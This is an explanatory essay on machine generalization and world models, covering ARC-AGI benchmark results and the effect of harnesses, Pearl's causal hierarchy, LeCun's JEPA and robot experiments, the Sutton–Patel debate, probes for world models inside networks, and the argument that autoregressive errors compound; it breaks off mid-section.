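François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, thinks that a score on any fixed task measures the wrong thing, because a developer can buy skill with enough data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula also weights each task and the level of skill reached, but the core of it is

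$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the information a system has before it starts learning the task, experience is the data it receives while learning, and generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond both. By this definition, a program that masters chess after millions of games is highly skilled but not very intelligent.

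Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to fit the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to another grid. Solvers need only basic notions of objects, counting and geometry, and the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so it is hard to prepare for any particular one.

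GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, reached 76% in December 2024. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which reasoning models at first scored only a few per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54% on it in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85% in February 2026.

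In its review of 2025, ARC Prize noted that Gemini 3 was translating the numbers in the grids into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor ARC. The model's training data probably included a lot of ARC material. The test puzzles were still hidden, but a solver that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles has more of what Chollet calls experience.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts this with the "passive" reasoning of the earlier puzzles. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A model loses marks for taking more actions than the baseline, so the test measures how much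 experience of the game the model needed. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%.

OpenAI found that part of the trouble came from the harness, the software that passes screens and moves between the game and the model. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

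ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra under two set-ups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features OpenAI built for the model. The scores below come from the semi-private games, which aren't open to the public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
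|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the same harness, which is still a very large rise for one generation.

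Astra had the same weights in both set-ups, so the gap came from how much of its own earlier thinking it could still use, not from anything it had learned in training. A low score in the Standard harness may therefore mean that a model worked out the rules of a game and then lost track of them, which is a failure of memory rather than of generalization. ARC Prize still thinks that a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes. That is a reasonable requirement for a general AI, but it makes comparisons between models and people unfair, because people could use their memories during the test.

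With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could complete the games. In a comment published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize singled out how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. Sutskever's claim, whether or not it was right in 2025, now looks wrong for games of this kind. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported the launch of a newer model. A day after that launch, in November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) put the new model's score at 100% and noted users' complaints about its faults. That score would be a big step if the model ran in the Standard harness, but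 almost no improvement on September's result if it used the adapter.

But counting actions leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it covers only experience inside the game, not the trillions of tokens, and possibly the many practice games, that came before. (The human players also brought a lifetime of experience, but far less text.) Efficiency can also be measured in money, and by that measure people are well ahead. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, so even Astra's cheapest run, at $17,332, cost as much as about 1,350 human attempts. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to deal with.

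### Do broad training data solve the problem?

The main reply to the critics is that a model trained on nearly everything will rarely encounter anything new. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the best early example. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, without using ImageNet's labelled training set. It matched a standard network's 76% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but scored 60% to the network's 25% on sketches of the same kinds of object, and 72% to 33% on household objects in odd positions and places. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues varied the possible causes one at a time and traced most of this robustness to the diversity of the training images. Broad data and large models also seem to reduce reliance on texture. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that their largest vision model classified images by shape rather than texture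 87% of the time, close to the human rate.

Whether a model generalized or had already seen something similar matters a great deal for predicting what it will do with a truly new case, though it needn't matter to someone who only wants the right answer. When Patel said to Sutton that language models had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad problems, Sutton replied that nobody really knows what information the models already had. For that reason, he called them "not a good way to do science". He added that finding the only way to solve a class of problems doesn't count as generalizing well, because a network generalizes well when it settles on a good solution where it could have settled on a bad one.

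Patel answered that programming meets that condition, because a library can satisfy its specification in many ways and models increasingly choose designs that developers like. Sutton credited the people who keep adjusting the models until they work. This reply makes his view hard to refute, because he could explain any success the same way. His argument would be stronger if he could name in advance a kind of problem that nobody had adjusted the models for and on which they would fail.

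Testing a model on material that appeared after its training doesn't fully settle whether it can perform outside its training data. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised that challenge, but it may have learned relevant strategies from the many things players had written about how to win the first *Slay the Spire*, which had been popular for years.

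A better method is to control the training data. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for CLIP in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They sorted a huge collection of web images by style, trained models on natural photographs alone, and tested them on drawings and other renditions. Much of CLIP's advantage disappeared, so much of it had come from seeing drawings in training. They concluded that web-scale data create an illusion of generalizing to new domains. Their result supports the main reply's explanation of why CLIP works so well, and also the critics' view of what the learning method can do without such data.

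Experiments on language have tested whether networks can handle the new combinations that Bengio and colleagues had in mind. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and "run left", but taught them "jump" only by itself. The networks then got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. Five years later, Lake and Baroni largely overcame this by changing how they trained a standard type of network. They gave it a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so it had to learn how to combine words instead of memorising what each one meant. It then handled new combinations about as well as people did, although it still failed when it had to produce longer sequences than those in training. A neural network can evidently learn to recombine what it knows, but this one did so because two researchers had designed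 its training for that purpose, much as Sutton would expect.

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on a small language model that they trained from scratch to write out its reasoning step by step. The problems combined two operations, replacing each letter with one further along the alphabet and rotating the order of the letters. The model was perfect on combinations included in its training. When the training included every pairing except two replacements in a row, the model got almost none of the double-replacement problems right, even though it had been trained on replacement paired with rotation. A little training on the missing pairing fixed the problem. A large model might well have done better, but testing this would require training a model of commercial size from scratch with chosen material left out, which few organisations could afford just for a test.

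## Prediction, cause and effect, and models of the world

Some questions can't be answered from a given type of data, however much of it there is. Judea Pearl, who received the 2011 Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, raised this objection to deep learning, telling Quanta Magazine in 2018 that all its impressive achievements "amount to just curve fitting". Training finds a function that fits the data. However good the fit, the function describes which things go together, and that may not be enough to predict what would happen if someone changed one of them.

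LeCun doesn't mind the description, and said in his interview with Fridman that intelligence may well be statistics "of a particular kind". He said he is interested in how a system can learn the mechanisms behind what it observes. *Against LLM reductionism* objects more generally to the word "just" in such charges, because it leads readers to assume that nothing sophisticated happens inside a language model. But part of Pearl's charge is a mathematical result.

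### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

- **Association** is about what one fact tells us about another, such as how likely recovery is among patients who took a drug. He writes this as $P(y \mid x)$.
- **Intervention** is about what would happen if someone acted, for example by giving the drug to everyone. He writes this as $P(y \mid do(x))$, where *do* means that someone sets $x$ from outside, overriding whatever normally decides it.
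- **Counterfactuals** are about cases that have already happened. Would this patient, who took the drug and stayed ill, have recovered without it?

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half with a mild illness and half with a severe one, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases. These are the numbers who recover:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
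| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

A network that predicts recovery from treatment alone will learn the bottom row. Its predictions will be correct for this hospital, since treated patients really do recover less often. But anyone who took them as advice would stop using the drug, which raises the recovery rate by 10 points in both groups. To find out what would happen if everyone were treated, we have to weight each group by its share of all patients:

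$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treat})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$$

The same sum for treating no one gives $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$.

The calculation is right only because the severity came before the treatment, so data on how ill each patient was would not be enough on its own. A second hospital, where doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug and record each patient's condition a week later, could have a table with exactly the same numbers. In that hospital, 400 of the 500 treated patients became severely ill, compared with 100 of the 500 untreated ones, so the drug does harm. Treating everyone would give 50% recovery and treating no one 70%.

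The two hospitals should do opposite things even though their tables are identical. No learning method can tell from the table which hospital it describes, and data on more patients of the same kind wouldn't help. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally that, for almost every causal system, associations alone don't determine the effects of interventions.

Even a perfect experiment cannot settle some counterfactuals. If a trial found that 40% of severely ill patients recover with the drug and 30% without it, that result is consistent with the drug saving 10 in every 100 and harming nobody, but also with it saving 40 and preventing 30 others from recovering.

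This limit comes from the data, and it applies to a human statistician with the same table as much as to a neural network. It doesn't rule out a network learning about causes from another kind of data.

### Acting, and reading about other people's actions

A system can get such data by acting. LeCun told Fridman that a system's model of the world should take the system's own actions as an input, which will push it towards learning what causes what. If software at the first hospital chose treatments at random, it would soon find the 65% and the 55%. RL agents do something similar when they explore, but few hospitals would let them experiment on patients.

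LeCun added that a system can also learn causes by watching others act. But at the first hospital, an observer who watched the doctors without seeing how ill the patients were would conclude that the drug was harmful. Watching is enough only if the observer can see whatever influenced the choice, or if the choice was random.

Language models have another way around the problem, because the text they are trained on includes reports of clinical trials, repair manuals, and explanations of why things happened, not just passive measurements. Pearl himself said in a 2023 interview with Amstat News that the people who wrote the text already had causal models, so a language model can cite their conclusions without access to the data. The result about the two hospitals therefore doesn't show that a language model must be wrong about the drug, since its training text may include a report of the trial.

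Two studies from 2023 suggest that language models were much better at repeating known causal relationships than at working out new ones. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and it correctly identified which one caused the other 97% of the time. Zhijing Jin and colleagues described correlations between abstract variables and asked 17 models whether a causal claim followed. The models did little better than chance. Both studies predate models that reason at length before answering, so newer models may not have this weakness.

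Passive training can also teach a system how to experiment. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents solely by having them imitate an expert that ran small experiments and then used the results. Once allowed to act, the agents could experiment on systems with causal structures that had never appeared in training, and use what they learned. Pearl's levels still apply to these agents, but they can collect the missing data themselves.

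### Why LeCun stopped trying to predict pixels

LeCun also thinks systems should learn by predicting, but he disagrees about what they should predict. He told Manyika that he had worked on video for at least ten years, hoping that a system that learned to predict the next frames would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. To his surprise, prediction worked for text first.

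He explains that a language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them. This is impossible for video frames, because even a small colour picture has about 150,000 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. The next frame also depends on things the camera never recorded, such as a gust of wind that is about to move the leaves.

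A network that can make only one prediction will blur it when several outcomes are possible. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will be white (1) if the ball goes that way and black (0) if it doesn't. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, and the same is true for the pixel on the right. The best prediction by this measure is a picture of two grey balls, even though neither outcome looks like that.

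Some developers cut video into small squares, convert them into word-like units and train a large model on those. LeCun says this doesn't work very well. But diffusion models weaken his argument that models can't learn useful distributions over video frames. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, producing one sharp picture at a time without computing a probability for every alternative. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) used learned video generation to create scenes that a user could walk around in for a few minutes.

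However, a sharp video can still be wrong. In early 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues showed video generators the start of filmed physical events and compared the continuations with what had happened. How realistic a continuation looked had little to do with how well it followed physics. LeCun can also argue that predicting most of this detail is wasted effort, because a driver deciding whether to brake doesn't need to know where every leaf will be.

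He would rather the system find a description that leaves out what it can't predict. His example is the gas law, $PV = nRT$, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, amount and temperature, without using the positions of individual molecules. He thinks both science and intelligence depend on finding descriptions like this.

### Planning with a world model

A world model, as LeCun defines it, predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action:

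$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

It answers questions at Pearl's second level, provided that it's accurate. It also allows planning through a method that engineers have used since the 1960s, called model-predictive control. LeCun gives the example of NASA computing the paths of rockets. The planner repeats these steps:

1. Propose a sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$.
2. Run the model forward to predict the state $s_T$ at the end.
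3. Compute a cost $C(s_T)$, such as the distance between the rocket and the space station.
4. Change the actions to reduce the cost. If $f$ and $C$ are smooth, backpropagation gives the slope of the cost for each action, just as it does for weights in training.
5. When the plan is good enough, carry out its first action, observe the real result and plan again.

The last step lets the planner work with an imperfect model. Suppose a cart has to travel 9 metres in three pushes, and the model predicts that each push will move it exactly as far as intended. The first plan is three pushes of 3 metres. On a rough floor, the first push moves the cart only 2 metres, which leaves 7, so the planner changes the remaining two pushes to 3.5 metres each. The cart will still fall short, but by less than under the original plan.

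The main advantage over a trained policy is that a new goal needs only a new cost. Someone who wants the cart at 6 metres changes $C$ and keeps the model, whereas a policy that learned to reach 9 metres may need more practice. LeCun thinks people deal with unfamiliar situations in this way, and that a pure LLM cannot. (Developers have since added forms of search and long reasoning to language models, which is a separate dispute.)

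Engineers can write $f$ by hand for rockets, but nobody can do that for a kitchen, so LeCun wants machines to learn it. He also wants higher levels that predict further ahead in less detail, but in the Fridman interview he said he had no idea how to get a machine to learn such a hierarchy of action plans.

### JEPA and the problem of collapse

LeCun's proposal for learning $f$ is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation. Take a video with part of it hidden. Training goes as follows:

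1. One encoder turns the visible part $x$ into a representation $s_x$.
2. Another encoder turns the hidden part $y$ into a representation $s_y$.
3. A third network, the predictor, tries to compute $s_y$ from $s_x$. For a world model, it also receives an action.
4. The error is the distance between the predicted and the actual $s_y$, and training reduces it.

The system never has to generate the missing pixels. If the exact movement of the leaves is unpredictable, the encoder can reduce the error by leaving it out of $s_y$.

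Unfortunately, the model can reduce the error further by leaving out everything. If the encoders output the same list of zeros for every video, the predictor only has to output zeros, and the error is exactly 0. This is called collapse, and the result is useless because the representation is the same for a car crash and an empty room.

In the early 1990s LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs were building a system to check signatures. They avoided collapse by also training on pairs that should not match, pushing the representations of different people's signatures apart. LeCun no longer likes this method, because long representations can differ in so many ways that training needs a huge number of mismatched pairs.

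He was far more excited about VICReg, which needs only matching pairs. It penalises any number in the representation that hardly varies from one input to the next, which discourages the encoder from producing a constant output. It also penalises numbers that rise and fall together, because otherwise the encoder could satisfy the first rule by repeating one useful number many times. In 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a simpler requirement, that the representations of all inputs together should form a round, bell-shaped cloud, which rules out a constant output because it is a single point.

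None of these rules specifies which information is important for the encoder to keep. LeCun told Fridman about image systems that had learned to produce the same representation when a picture was shifted or resized. They recognised objects well but located them poorly, because training had removed the information about position and size. A JEPA could similarly lose information that is important but hard to predict. For example, it is much harder to predict whether a child is about to run into the road than what colour the parked cars will be.

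### What the robots did

The best-known test of the approach is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. To avoid collapse, they made the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first. Then they used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor that also takes a robot arm's actions as input.

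The team used the model to control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. A person gave the robot a photograph of the goal. The planner tested 800 random actions in the model, kept those whose predicted representation was closest to that of the photograph, and tested variations on them. After ten rounds, the robot carried out the best action. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. When the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25% of attempts.

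Planning took 16 seconds per action. With Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, it took 4 minutes and worked much less well, which supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful. But both planners looked only one action ahead in this comparison. For picking up and placing an object, people had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, so the system was not yet working out the steps itself, which is what LeCun says world models are for. The results also depended on the camera's position.

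Results on tests of intuitive physics have also been mixed. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested an earlier version of V-JEPA on pairs of videos in which one video showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one test, the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, while models that predicted pixels performed close to chance. Meta then released a harder test, IntPhys 2, on which most models, including V-JEPA 2, did little better than guessing, while people got nearly everything right.

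LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to develop the idea at his own company, AMI Labs. In a June 2026 talk reported by Observer, he said the company's models would predict the consequences of possible actions and choose which to take. He hopes to use them in factories, robots, wearable devices and health care, and thinks they might lead "all the way to human intelligence", though not next year. Observer's account of the talk included no test results. The best evidence for his programme is still the work he and his colleagues did at Meta.

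### What a person would say and what will happen

Sutton also wants world models, but he has a different reason for thinking language models lack them. In his interview with Patel, he said that a world model predicts what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. In his view, mimicking people, who do have models of the world, doesn't give a system one of its own.

The difference is easiest to see on questions that people often get wrong. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, one of which asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people would say arthritis, which is false. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. If a model is learning what people write, getting better at it includes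 learning their mistakes. Developers have since made models much more truthful, mostly through post-training.

Patel replied that to predict trillions of tokens, a network would have to build a model of the world the text describes. I think he is right that Sutton's distinction is too sharp. Training text includes logs in which someone types a command and a computer prints the result. To predict that result, a network has to predict what the computer did, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

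Sutton also said that a language model has no prediction of how a user will respond. Patel answered that you can ask it for one. Sutton accepted that it would answer, but said this wasn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model wouldn't be surprised if the user did something else, and wouldn't change. Patel pointed out that models working on a maths problem often notice that an approach has failed and try another. So they do change within a conversation. Sutton wants a lasting change in the weights, so his objection is about learning during use rather than about prediction.

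He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, a definition he takes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. He argues that predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which tokens arrive. In his view, no reply is better than another without a goal, so there is no "ground truth", or fact that could show a reply to be wrong. He concludes that a system can't have prior knowledge if there is no truth for it to know.

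The premise about influence is correct for pretraining but not for a model trained with RL to write programs. That model changes files, sees the results and gets a reward if the tests pass, and Sutton himself says that in RL the right thing to do is whatever gets reward. He also allowed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and it's hard to see why the goal of writing a program that passes its tests should be different. As of 2026, his point about goals applies to pretraining but not to the finished coding agents.

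I think the claim about prior knowledge is mistaken. Patel thought that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from reward. For that to work, the knowledge only has to be useful once there is a goal, and the failure of Karpathy's early web agent showed that it is.

Sutton had a better argument from history. He said that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers get attached to it and lose to people whose methods learn from experience. He admitted that he was speculating about the reason. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was stronger than AlphaGo, which had started with them. Sutton's argument is a forecast, and no one can refute it by pointing to today's models.

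RL also doesn't automatically teach a language model what its actions will cause. When developers train agents, they usually leave the computer's replies out of the error, so training adjusts what the model does without directly teaching it to predict those replies. Meta's Code World Model (2025) is an exception. Meta trained this language model to predict the values of a program's variables after each line of code runs. Sutton was criticising this kind of network, but it is predicting what will happen in the sense he meant.

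Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks children begin by imitating adults. Sutton replied that nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes or wave its arms, and that "squirrels don't go to school". Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error and prediction. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding a person. Patel wanted to explain what people can do that squirrels can't, such as reaching the moon.

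### The object on the table

In the Fridman interview, published in January 2022, LeCun made the unusually testable prediction that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains it.

He was wrong within about a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions with ease. GPT-4 may have been trained on LeCun's example, since transcripts of the interview are on the web, but it could also answer questions that were less likely to be online. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes one in which someone puts an ice cube in a glass of water, carries the glass to the living room in a black box, pours it out on the floor and takes the box to the kitchen. GPT-4 answered that the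 ice cube was on the living-room floor and would probably have melted after twenty minutes.

LeCun's argument assumed that the fact doesn't appear in text and that a model can't learn a physical fact that doesn't appear there. At least one of these premises must be false. The first was always doubtful, because people have written a great deal about friction, trays and moving trains. There is also evidence against the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid made of text. The model could then use other direction words correctly, even after they rotated the grid, but not when they assigned the words at random. It had evidently learned some of the structure of space from text.

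But this knowledge was patchy. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) found that the model did impressively on standard physics questions but made errors on some that were worded informally. In one, a parent and a toddler push toys off a table, and the parent's big truck lands further away than the child's little car. GPT-4 began its explanation with the truck's greater mass and momentum. Mass makes almost no difference here. A toy lands further away if it leaves the table faster, and adults push harder than toddlers.

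A year later Freethink published a question in which a man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables that remain on top. The answer is none, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered one or two. The article warned that models would soon be trained on the question's exact wording. More recently, Mindgard's *Some AI scribes think it’s impossible to hold a wooden ruler* described a medical chatbot that insisted a ruler must swing down when a patient lets go of one end, however firmly the patient holds the other. This is a single conversation reported by a company whose business is testing AI products, so it is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are.

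We would expect these failures from a model that had learned some physics from text but was easily misled by familiar words, so they don't support the claim that text could never teach physics. LeCun has since emphasized the quantity of information more. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot does from all the text online. But children who are blind from birth also learn that objects move with the table, even though they take in far less information. Touch may matter more than the amount of information, because a child who touches things is also acting on them.

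### Looking for world models inside networks

A correct answer doesn't show whether a network used a model of the world to reach it, so researchers have looked for such a model inside networks. In the classic experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model learned to produce legal moves almost every time.

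The researchers then trained a second, small network to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and this network got less than 2% of the squares wrong. In Pearl's terms this was only an association, since the model might contain the information without using it. So they intervened by changing the internal activity as if one piece had a different colour. The model's choice of moves changed to fit the altered board, which showed that it had built a representation of the board and was using it.

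Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent model of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always suggested legal turns and found good routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have needed flyovers. They tested coherence by comparing pairs of routes. If two routes end at the same junction, the model should allow the same continuations after both, and if they end at different junctions, it should allow at least one continuation after one route but not the other.

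An incoherent map hardly mattered until a ride left the model's chosen route. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal ones, the success rate of a model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to less than 70%. A model trained on random walks did far better. The team found a similar difference in Othello, where a model trained on random games had a coherent representation of the board but one trained on championship games didn't. Experts seldom make bad moves, so their games contain little information about what happens after one. This is a serious problem for learning by imitation, whether or not the data are text.

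In a 2025 study, Vafa and another group of colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity. The model predicted planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it a little further to output forces, it produced a law that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the researchers call this a "foundation model", a term for large models with broad training, although their main experiments used one with only 109 million parameters. Predicting orbits without forces is also not strange, since Kepler did it decades before Newton. Still, the study shows that a model can predict well without learning the mechanism, which was Pearl's complaint.

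Jonathan Richens and colleagues, however, have proved that agents with certain abilities must learn models of the world. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In 2025, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, they proved that any agent that can achieve many different goals involving several steps must contain a model of what its actions do. They also showed how to extract that model by watching the agent's choices.

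Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when an agent pushes it, and the agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A competent agent will choose "more than" when $k$ is 50 and "at most" when $k$ is 90. It will switch at a value of $k$ close to 70, which reveals the probability that the agent is in effect using. More pushes give a more precise estimate. An agent that was wrong about the probability would choose the wrong goal for some values of $k$, so it wouldn't be competent.

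The theorems are compatible with the taxi results. A model that gets lost after one unexpected turn can't achieve a wide range of goals, so the theorems don't imply that it has a coherent map. They are also compatible with LeCun's case for building a world model explicitly, because they don't show that any particular kind of training will produce a competent agent. But they undermine the common inference that a system can't have a world model if its developers never gave it one or trained it to have one, because any system that can reliably reach many different goals has one.

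The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that some language models now meet this condition in small worlds. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly worked out what the controls did, because it finished games without instructions in fewer actions than people. However, those games have fixed rules, and the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. Doctors don't have such complete information, and neither does software that learns from hospital records that omit how ill the patients were.

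## Whether mistakes multiply in word-by-word generation

A system that understands its situation can still fail at a long task because of one mistake. LeCun has argued that language models are bound to fail this way because they are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time and each token depends on all the earlier ones, including any that were wrong.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun made the argument in 2023, the year he spoke at NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, a public debate. A year later LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put it on a slide that declared these models "doomed". It goes as follows:

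1. Every token has some probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers.
2. An answer of $n$ tokens is correct only if none of its tokens does this.
3. The probability of a correct answer is therefore $(1-e)^n$.
4. This falls exponentially as answers get longer, and it's "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

If $e$ is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens the probability is about 1 in 22,000. Halving $e$ raises the probability for 1,000 tokens to 61%, but at 2,000 tokens it is back to 37%.

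Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says it assumes that the error rate is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun lists independence as an assumption in a version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and he called it "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

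The argument doesn't actually need independence. Let $e_t$ be the chance that token $t$ goes wrong when all the tokens before it were fine. Then the probability that nothing goes wrong is

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

however the errors depend on each other. This product falls at least exponentially as long as $e_t$ never drops below some fixed positive level. So the argument needs only two premises: the risk of a first mistake doesn't shrink towards zero, and nothing repairs a mistake.

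Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If an answer leaves the set only when no continuation could rescue it, recovery is impossible by definition. But $e$ must then be far smaller than the rate at which models make mistakes, because a model can nearly always write that the last step was wrong and redo it. If any mistake counts as leaving, $e$ is larger, but recovery is possible. The argument looks strongest when someone uses the ordinary rate of mistakes for $e$ and still treats every mistake as final.

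### Exposure bias

The worry that mistakes multiply is older than chatbots. During pretraining, a network always continues text that people wrote. In use, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike any in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio (Yoshua's brother) and colleagues with formalising it. The 2015 paper proposed feeding the network some of its own output during training.

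Robotics researchers had met the same problem when they trained machines to imitate people. A network that learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver has no examples of how to steer back when the car drifts towards the verge. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if the network errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert meets, the expected number of mistakes in a run of $T$ steps can grow as $\epsilon T^2$ instead of $\epsilon T$, because after one early mistake the network may err at every later step. In DAgger, a method they published with Geoffrey Gordon a year later, the network drives, the expert says what to do in the situations it gets into, and the network is trained on the answers.

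*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a defender of LeCun's argument who thought language models would similarly need a collection of their own mistakes with the right continuations, many times larger than the internet. Nobody has written such a collection, but reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, including those in which it went wrong halfway and recovered. This is also one way models learn to check their own work. Exposure bias is therefore a good objection to training by imitation alone, but a weaker one to models also trained on their own output.

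### Does every token carry the same risk?

LeCun doesn't seem to think so himself. When Fridman asked whether all the true statements in the training data would pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun said no, because training doesn't cover the many rarer questions. On this account, $e$ is tiny for familiar questions and large for strange ones. That may well be right, but it is an argument about generalization and would apply to short answers as much as to long ones.

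Arbuzov and colleagues also reject a single error rate. They divide the tokens of a text into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and $n-k$ others that the surrounding words largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

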